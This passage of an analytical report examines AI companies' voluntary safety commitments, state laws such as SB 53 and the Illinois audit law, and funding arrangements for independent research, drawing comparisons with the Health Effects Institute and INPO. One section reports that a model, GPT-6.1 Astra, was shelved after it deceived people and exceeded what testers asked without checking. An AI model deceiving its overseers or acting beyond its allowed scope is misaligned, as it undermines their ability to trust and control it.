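This does not prove that signing did harm. Suppose each group has eight companies, and their changes typically differ from the group average by about 10 points. The margin of error is then about 11 points, so the true effect could be from −13 to +9 points. The commitment may also have influenced companies that never signed it, if customers began to expect the same from every company. King and Lenox suggest this as one possible explanation for why chemical companies outside Responsible Care began improving faster after 1990. If so, the comparison would hide the commitment's benefit.

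### The White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight promises to the White House about their most powerful models. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the promises into 30 yes-or-no checks and scored all 16 companies on what they had published by the end of 2024.

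| Promise | Checks | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated images and audio | 4 | 92% |
| Report publicly on models' abilities and limits | 7 | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Share information about risks | 4 | 53% |
| Red-team their models | 3 | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report faults | 2 | 34% |
| Protect model weights from theft | 3 | 17% or 23% |

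OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic with 80%. Apple scored lowest, with 13%, though it had the least time to meet its commitments. The average was 53%.

The last row has two figures because the paper contradicts itself about Palantir. Its text gives Palantir no credit for protecting weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but its table gives full marks. The average is 17% with no credit and 23% with full marks.

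The 92% for marking images and audio is misleading, because half of the companies made neither and got full points anyway. The eight companies that did make images or audio averaged 84%, which is still the best result for any promise. The unearned points also raise the other companies' total scores. For example, a company that made neither and scored 13 out of 30, or 43%, would have 9 out of 26, or 35%, without those four checks.

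Two people scored each of the 480 combinations of company and check, and they agreed on 363 (75.6%). Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement, which is generous. If both scorers said yes about half the time, they would have agreed on about half the combinations by chance, so 75.6% is roughly halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Much of the disagreement came from vague promises. It is hard to say what a company must do to "protect children", and Meta got that point for working with child protection groups even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse.

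The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, averaging 74% against 41% for the rest. Joining the forum helped a company earn credit for having a way to share information on risks, but that credit explains only about 3 percentage points of the 34-point gap. Size and money are more likely explanations. Early signing doesn't explain the gap well, because Inflection, which signed in the first group but didn't join the forum, scored only 37%.

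A company can score low without having broken a promise, because only one of the eight promises was about publishing anything, and a company has good reason not to describe how it guards its model weights. High scores also don't establish that the promises changed anything. Wang and colleagues scored only companies that had signed, and their automated search covered conduct since the beginning of 2023, six months before anyone signed, so some of the conduct that earned points may have come before the promises. They acknowledge that the public can't tell how much companies changed what they did, and recommend that future commitments require regular reports.

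A follow-up could score the same 30 checks as of June 2023 and add companies that didn't sign, such as xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek. Few companies are good candidates, because nearly all the leading American developers signed.

### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and others joined them later. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found frameworks from 12 companies and named six signatories that had published none, including Mistral and Zhipu. Neither group includes IBM and Samsung, which were among the original 16. With those two added, the share that kept the promise is between 60% (12 of 20) and 70% (14 of 20), depending on whether one counts IBM and Samsung as having kept it.

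Alibaba and DeepSeek didn't sign and hadn't published frameworks, which suggests that signing made a difference. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks before the summit, so at most nine of the 12 frameworks could have been responses to it.

Stelling and colleagues, who worked at the nonprofit SaferAI, then scored the commitments in the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. A company that copied the best clause on each point from its competitors would score 54%, so most companies could promise far more using only existing clauses.

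The standard was deliberately demanding, and a member of the team had helped write it. The paper discloses that SaferAI had also contributed to the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, but AI Lab Watch, which also counts conduct outside the frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

The frameworks' wording matters more here than the ranking. Many use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development. A company can hardly break a promise that it "may consider" something, so a search for broken promises will favour the companies that promised least. It helps to report both how many checkable acts each company promised and the share it carried out. None of the 12 companies promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

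### Broken, weakened and kept promises

xAI provides the clearest broken promise. It committed in its framework to share evaluation results, then released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers normally do so. It also changed the rules. A draft of the framework contained specific thresholds for dangerous abilities, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks, but xAI left those thresholds out of the final version that August. Someone who scored xAI only against the final version would miss this, so the investigator should score conduct against each version of a promise.

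OpenAI weakened its framework more openly. Its April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* says that the company does not deploy models with "High" capability until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. But *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reports a new clause that lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI attached conditions, including that the change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

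Anthropic described its May 2025 policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, and replaced it in February 2026. *Time* reported that the new version dropped the promise not to train a model unless Anthropic could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance, and that the company's leaders saw little point in stopping alone while competitors carried on.

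Both revisions make a company's restraint depend partly on what its rivals do. That may be sensible, since a cautious company that falls behind might leave careless ones in the lead. But if every company relaxes its commitments when another does, the least careful one sets the standard for all.

The best recent evidence on the other side is OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October 2026. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model showed what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and went beyond what testers had asked of it without checking with them. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) notes that people had expected the model to be much better at handling tasks without human help.

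OpenAI gave up a product while its competitors kept releasing theirs, as one would expect if it takes the danger seriously. The sacrifice was limited, however, because OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra only weeks earlier and went on to release GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Customers also don't want a model that deceives them, so ordinary quality control might have led to the same decision.

It is also unclear whether OpenAI was keeping a promise. The published explanation refers to a safety "bar" but leaves out whether the model had crossed a threshold in the framework. OpenAI's leaders can reject the advice of its internal safety group, so outsiders would need to know what the group recommended. If it advised against release and the leaders agreed, the framework worked. If the leaders acted on their own judgement, the decision is better evidence of how they think than of whether the framework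 works.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 after much of the industry opposed it. In 2025, Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote that bill, introduced SB 53, which concentrates on disclosure. In August, OpenAI wrote to Newsom asking California to treat a company as compliant if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a US federal agency. Several trade associations lobbied against the bill. Anthropic endorsed it in September. Legislators removed a requirement for independent audits before passing the bill, and Newsom signed it the same month Anthropic endorsed it.

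New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Jack Clark of Anthropic criticised it as too broad. Leading the Future, the super PAC that opposes state AI laws, chose Alex Bores, one of the bill's sponsors, as the first politician it would try to defeat. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to bring it closer to SB 53. The agreed version has no ban on release and caps the fine for a first violation at $1 million. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported this version, which takes effect in January 2027.

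Comparing SB 53 with the earlier promises shows how much the law added.

| Duty in SB 53 | Earlier promise | What the law added |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Seoul, 2024 | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| Explain important changes to the framework | None that most companies shared | A deadline of 30 days |
| Publish a report with each new model | White House, 2023 | A legal duty |
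| Report critical safety incidents | A general White House promise to share information | A state office to report to, normally within 15 days |
| Protect employees who report dangers | Some companies' own policies | Legal protection |

The New York law gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The main duties in both laws apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest of these developers and 0.01% for one with $10 billion. Stelling and colleagues add that it remains legally unclear what would count as a violation of a company's own framework. Companies also have a reason to keep the wording vague, because each additional promise is one more they could violate.

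Companies can also separate what they promise from what the law enforces. In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how it meets California's law and the EU code (OpenAI, 2026). The framework says that the older Preparedness Framework will continue to cover practices that go beyond legal requirements, and that the two may define catastrophic risk differently. Anthropic had published a separate compliance framework in December 2025, which Stelling and colleagues found less comprehensive than its voluntary policy. There are good reasons to keep the documents separate, since a legal document has to use the law's definitions. But a regulator would presumably enforce the legal document, in which case the company could still weaken its broader promises without a fine.

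### Did the promises delay the law or prepare it?

The argument that voluntary commitments delayed regulation starts with the White House commitments, which the companies said they would follow until regulations on the same issues came into force. Congress has not passed such regulations. At state level, the provisions that would have constrained companies most, such as New York's ban on releasing unreasonably risky models, were removed during negotiations. Much of what remained was close to what the companies had already promised, so on this reading the promises set an upper limit on what lawmakers could ask for.

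Voluntary commitments may have prepared the way for legislation by giving lawmakers something to copy. Safety frameworks barely existed before 2023, and once several companies had published them, it was hard to argue that the rest couldn't. SB 53 became law only 16 months after the Seoul summit, which is quick for a new kind of regulation. In his veto message on SB 1047, Newsom mainly objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, and he did not argue that the companies' promises had made a law unnecessary.

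The evidence that voluntary commitments prepared the way for legislation is somewhat stronger for disclosure, where the wording of the laws can be traced to the promises, than for limits on what companies may release. An investigator could test whether commitments delayed legislation by searching hearings, letters and veto messages for every mention of a voluntary commitment, and counting how often the speaker used it as a reason to wait and how often as a model for a rule. Companies' support for SB 53 is weak evidence of their motives, since they were already doing much of what the law required. Their lobbying on Illinois's requirement for independent audits, which few of them had accepted voluntarily, would be better evidence.

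## Funding arrangements that limit influence

Companies sometimes keep funding research that goes against their interests. The best-known example is the Health Effects Institute in Boston, which studies air pollution with money from vehicle makers and the EPA.

### The Health Effects Institute

In 1977 Congress required vehicle companies to test the health effects of their emissions. The companies and the EPA distrusted each other, and each side produced what *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence* (Greenbaum, 2022) calls "dueling, defensive science". In 1980 the two sides set up the Health Effects Institute to produce studies they could both trust. Greenbaum was the institute's president when the paper came out.

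The EPA and the companies each typically pay half, and they agree on who sits on the board. The board appoints two committees without asking the sponsors. One committee chooses projects by competition, and the other reviews the results. The institute publishes the results whether they are positive or negative. Sponsors can suggest priorities for its five-year plan but have no part in choosing or reviewing studies. The institute takes no position on policy, because its board worries that people would read later results as a defence of earlier positions.

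Its most famous project concerned Harvard's Six Cities study, which had followed 8,111 adults for 14 to 16 years. Death rates were 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. An American Cancer Society study of 552,138 adults found a 17% difference. In 1997 the EPA used both studies to support new limits on fine particles, and industry groups attacked them. Harvard had promised participants confidentiality and would not release the raw data. Harvard School of Public Health's *Prevailing winds* describes protesters from an industry-backed group who wore white lab coats and carried signs reading "Harvard, release the data!"

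Harvard and the Cancer Society asked the Health Effects Institute to organise a reanalysis and gave the chosen team access to the data. The institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study* (2000) reports a relative risk of 1.28 for the Six Cities study, compared with 1.26 in the original, and 1.18 for the Cancer Society study, compared with 1.17. The reanalysis therefore supported the findings that industry had disputed.

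The result arguably suited the other sponsor, the EPA, which had its new limits at stake, but the team also published findings that complicated the EPA's case. In the Cancer Society data, the link between fine particles and deaths weakened when the team allowed for sulphur dioxide or for similarities between neighbouring cities. In the Six Cities data, the link weakened substantially when the team allowed for the decline in pollution during the study, though it remained statistically significant.

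Twenty-five years later, Ford, General Motors and Toyota were still sponsors, and ExxonMobil and the American Petroleum Institute were among the other supporters, according to the Health Effects Institute's *Annual Report 2025* (2025). The same report describes a study that found oil and gas activity was the main source of air pollution around sites in Texas, New Mexico and Colorado. A grant record on HigherGov shows that the EPA is helping to fund the plan for 2025 to 2030.

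This is a good record, though much of the evidence for it comes from the institute itself. Sponsors may also stay for reasons other than respect for the science, such as a say in the five-year plan. The design protects the results of individual studies from bias much better than it protects the choice of research topics.

### The nuclear operators' institute

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) looks much less independent. American utilities founded it in December 1979, nine months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. They fund it, their executives sit on its board, and it keeps its assessments confidential. Even so, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, which considered INPO as a model for oil companies, concluded that INPO appeared to have made nuclear plants safer.

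When the commission studied it, INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. About 20 people, some on loan from other utilities, spent two weeks at the site and graded it from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year, INPO's president met privately with the chief executives of all 26 utilities and told them every site's grade. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain why at the meeting.

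Utilities faced financial and regulatory pressure as well as embarrassment. Their insurer could see INPO's grades and charged the best sites less, and the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) could close a plant. From 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, where some employees slept on the job. The company's response did not satisfy INPO, and the NRC ordered a shutdown. An INPO panel then condemned the company's restart plan, and several top executives lost their jobs.

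In *Why is INPO far more effective*, Devanney attributes INPO's effectiveness to insurance rather than the regulator. Federal law in effect made the plants insure one another, so each utility had a financial stake in the others' safety. Peach Bottom faced pressure from both insurance and the regulator, so the case can't show which mattered more, but the regulator closed the plant.

INPO also worked only on safety, whereas the American Petroleum Institute wrote safety standards for offshore drilling while lobbying for the oil industry. One industry representative told the commission that those standards had come to reflect the "lowest common denominator".

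INPO's position has since weakened. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for suppliers. The NRC, meanwhile, plans fewer inspections, and its chair has justified this by citing the industry's strong safety culture. If the regulator does less because INPO exists, utilities have less reason to fear the consequences of ignoring INPO.

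The Frontier Model Forum has a similar board and source of money, but it doesn't inspect its members or grade them.

### Five design choices

| Choice | What limits influence | How it can fail | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the projects | Reviewers whom the funder did not appoint | The funder has already narrowed the subject | How many projects could embarrass the funder |
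| Who can block publication | Nobody, under a written contract | A confidentiality clause covers the results that matter most | How many projects never led to a public report |
| How long the money lasts | A fixed term of several years | Researchers become cautious as renewal approaches | Whether funding continued after unwelcome results |
| Who else pays | Funders with opposing interests | All the funders want the same thing | Whether the body could survive without its largest funder |
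| Who owns the data | The researchers, who must share them | The company can withdraw access | Whether anyone else has reanalysed the data |

Having several funders helps only if they disagree. Six AI companies that each pay a sixth of a budget may all prefer voluntary rules, whereas the EPA and the vehicle makers wanted different things from the same study. Long-term funding is also not enough by itself. Philip Morris International pledged a huge sum to the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World, but the contract fixed the subject of the foundation's work.

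A company can also benefit from funding research that is never published. *How can the integrity of occupational and environmental health research be maintained* (Baur, Soskolne and Bero, 2019) describes companies offering scientists generous resources but restricting what they may publish. This gives the company control of the results and keeps the scientists too busy to do other work.

The most useful outside test is whether a company renews funding after an unwelcome result. Suppose a company funds 40 projects, and 10 reach conclusions it dislikes. It renews five of those 10 (50%) and 24 of the other 30 (80%). If the conclusions had no effect on renewal, a gap at least this large against the unwelcome projects would still occur about 8% of the time, so one company's record may not be enough to show an effect. The investigator should also count how many projects could have reached conclusions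 the company disliked, because a company that funds only harmless subjects can renew every grant without supporting any unwelcome work.

### What disclosure does

Disclosure is the easiest safeguard to adopt and the one journals rely on most. Baur and colleagues consider it necessary but not sufficient, and experiments suggest it can backfire.

In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked students to estimate the value of coins in a jar they saw only briefly and from a distance. Other students, who could examine the jar closely, advised them. When advisers earned more for accurate estimates, they suggested about $16 on average. When they earned more for high estimates, they suggested about $20 if the estimators didn't know this, and about $24 if they did. Estimators who knew about the conflict of interest discounted the advice more, but not enough to offset the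 extra exaggeration, and they earned less than estimators who didn't know.

The advisers may have exaggerated because they expected the estimators to discount what they said. They may also have felt freer to mislead people who had been warned.

In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people trusted an adviser less after the adviser disclosed a conflict of interest, but felt more pressure to follow the advice because refusing might look like an accusation. The pressure eased when someone else made the disclosure or when people could decide in private. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to accept a conflict of interest. Many who expected to have to disclose it turned it down, so their advice was less biased.

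A journal article differs from advice about a jar of coins because other scientists may be able to check the data and a reader feels no social pressure to agree with the author. But these results suggest that disclosure works best when a researcher can still refuse the money, and that someone other than the researcher should publish the tie. Disclosure also gives investigators the records they need to study influence, a benefit the experiments did not measure.

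### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project, led by the UK AI Security Institute, is the AI arrangement that most resembles the Health Effects Institute. It pays outside researchers to work on alignment. Its funders include the British, Canadian and Australian governments, several philanthropic organisations, and Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI.

According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the funding programme received more than 800 applications in its first round, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of the £27 million total, or 21%, so the programme could probably continue without OpenAI's money.

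A public body runs the project, which is a real strength, so the companies are more likely to influence it in other ways. They already do a lot of alignment research, and an alignment grant is unlikely to pay for research on whether they should be liable for harm. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* points out that the advisory board includes Zico Kolter, who also sits on OpenAI's board. Some of the support is computing power from Amazon and Anthropic rather than cash, and a researcher who depends on one company's computers may find it hard to switch.

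The project's weakest point is how long its funding lasts. When the UK AI Security Institute announced the 60 grants, it said applications for another round would open in the summer. According to the institute's *The Alignment Project*, a similar programme in 2026 is now unlikely, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants. Researchers who hoped for a second grant may have to seek funding elsewhere, possibly from the companies.

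It is too early to count unwelcome results, but the 41 shortlisted applicants who got nothing would make a good comparison group if the institute shared their names with researchers in confidence.

### AVERI and other funding rules

Miles Brundage launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, in January 2026 after seven years at OpenAI. AVERI wants outside auditors to examine every frontier developer. It accepts credits for using companies' models but no cash from frontier developers, according to TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI* (2026). In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage lists five companies that have offered credits, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and says that no donor provides a majority of AVERI's funding.

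The distinction between credits and cash is sensible because credits can't pay salaries. A company that withdrew them would disrupt AVERI's tests without putting anyone out of work. The rule still allows weaker ties. AVERI takes donations from current non-executive employees of frontier companies, which METR does not. Coefficient Giving also donates to AVERI, so AVERI may have some exposure to AI shares.

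Another donor, the AI Underwriting Company, sells insurance for AI and writes standards that auditors could use. It would benefit if audits became common, but it would lose money if lenient audits led it to insure dangerous products. Funding from an insurer may therefore be safer than funding from a developer, for much the same reason that insurance helped INPO.

AVERI's funding is fairly short-term. At its launch, it had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for 14 staff and two years of work, according to *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (Kahn, 2026). Brundage told Kahn that AVERI is a think tank and doesn't want to become an auditor, although it plans some pilot audits. An outsider could test its independence by looking for recommendations that the companies oppose and checking whether those companies still offered it credits afterward.

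Other organisations accept company money within limits. The Partnership on AI treats its main corporate funding as general support, so that a company can't attach its money to a particular programme, according to its *Transparency and Governance*. This does little to prevent a company from threatening to withdraw the whole contribution. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety and tests models for companies, caps its income from for-profit developers at 10% of revenue, according to its *We are committed to transparency*. The cap weakens that threat much more, because an organisation can usually survive losing a tenth of its income.

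FAR.AI's contracts offer weaker protection for publication. It says that confidentiality agreements often prevent it from commenting on tests of unreleased models, though it won't sign anything that limits what it can say about public ones. This refusal protects public debate after a release, but the results most relevant to whether a company should release a model may stay private.

Apollo Research generally charges companies the market rate and refuses work if its pay depends on the outcome, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest*. This removes the most direct incentive to report favorable results. A company can still decline to hire Apollo again, so the number of clients that return after a critical report would be better evidence of Apollo's independence than the policy.

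Direct company grants to outside researchers should also be checked for funder influence. A separate nonprofit administers the AI Safety Fund, but the fund's advisory committee includes experts from AI companies, so the companies may have more say over projects than vehicle makers have at the Health Effects Institute.

### Who pays the auditor in Illinois

In July 2026, Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of frontier developers. From January 2028, frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year must hire a third-party auditor every year. The auditor reports on whether the developer has complied with the law's section on safety frameworks, according to DLA Piper (2026). Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to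 Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

Illinois law forbids the auditor and the developer to have a financial interest in each other, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. But the developer chooses the auditor and presumably pays the fee. If an audit firm earned $20 million a year, $4 million of it from one developer, losing that client over a harsh report would cost the firm 20% of its income. Few companies are large enough to need these audits, so the firm might struggle to find a replacement.

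*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired and paid the firms that measured their pollution. For a random group of factories, the researchers instead assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the legal limit, and the factories then reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much the source of the fee mattered by itself.

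Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a similar fund for AI that frontier companies would pay into. Its independence would depend on who ran it, since a board of company executives could still choose lenient auditors. Brundage suggests a body that would check the auditors' work and could fine them or remove their accreditation. It would resemble the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after accounting scandals such as Enron's.

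Even a tough auditor can hold a company only to the commitments in its framework, and many frameworks contain only weak commitments. The developer has to publish only a "high-level summary" of the auditor's report, within 30 days of receiving it, so the public will see less than the auditor does. An investigator could compare summaries from different auditors and check whether developers tend to replace auditors who find violations.

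### The cost of refusing company money

The simplest rule is to take nothing from companies. IAPS, an AI policy think tank, accepts no money from for-profit organisations. A policy group probably gives up relatively little by following this rule, because it can do much of its work with public documents.

According to Altiorem's *Frontier AI auditing*, a summary of a 2026 paper by Brundage and dozens of co-authors, most current assessments rely on public information or on limited access that developers control. An evaluator who refuses all ties to developers might be unable to test a model until it is on sale, too late to advise against its release. An evaluator who accepts free access can test the model earlier but may worry about losing that access after a critical report.

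Refusing company money also makes it harder to hire good people, since the companies can pay them far more. INPO solved this by using its members' money to match industry salaries. An AI auditor funded only by charities might be more independent than INPO but less able to find faults.

The law can reduce these drawbacks by separating access from funding. Under the EU's code of practice, companies whose models pose systemic risks need to give external evaluators free access for testing, Kahn reports. An evaluator could then refuse a company's money and still examine its model, as long as the company can't choose the evaluators it expects to be lenient.
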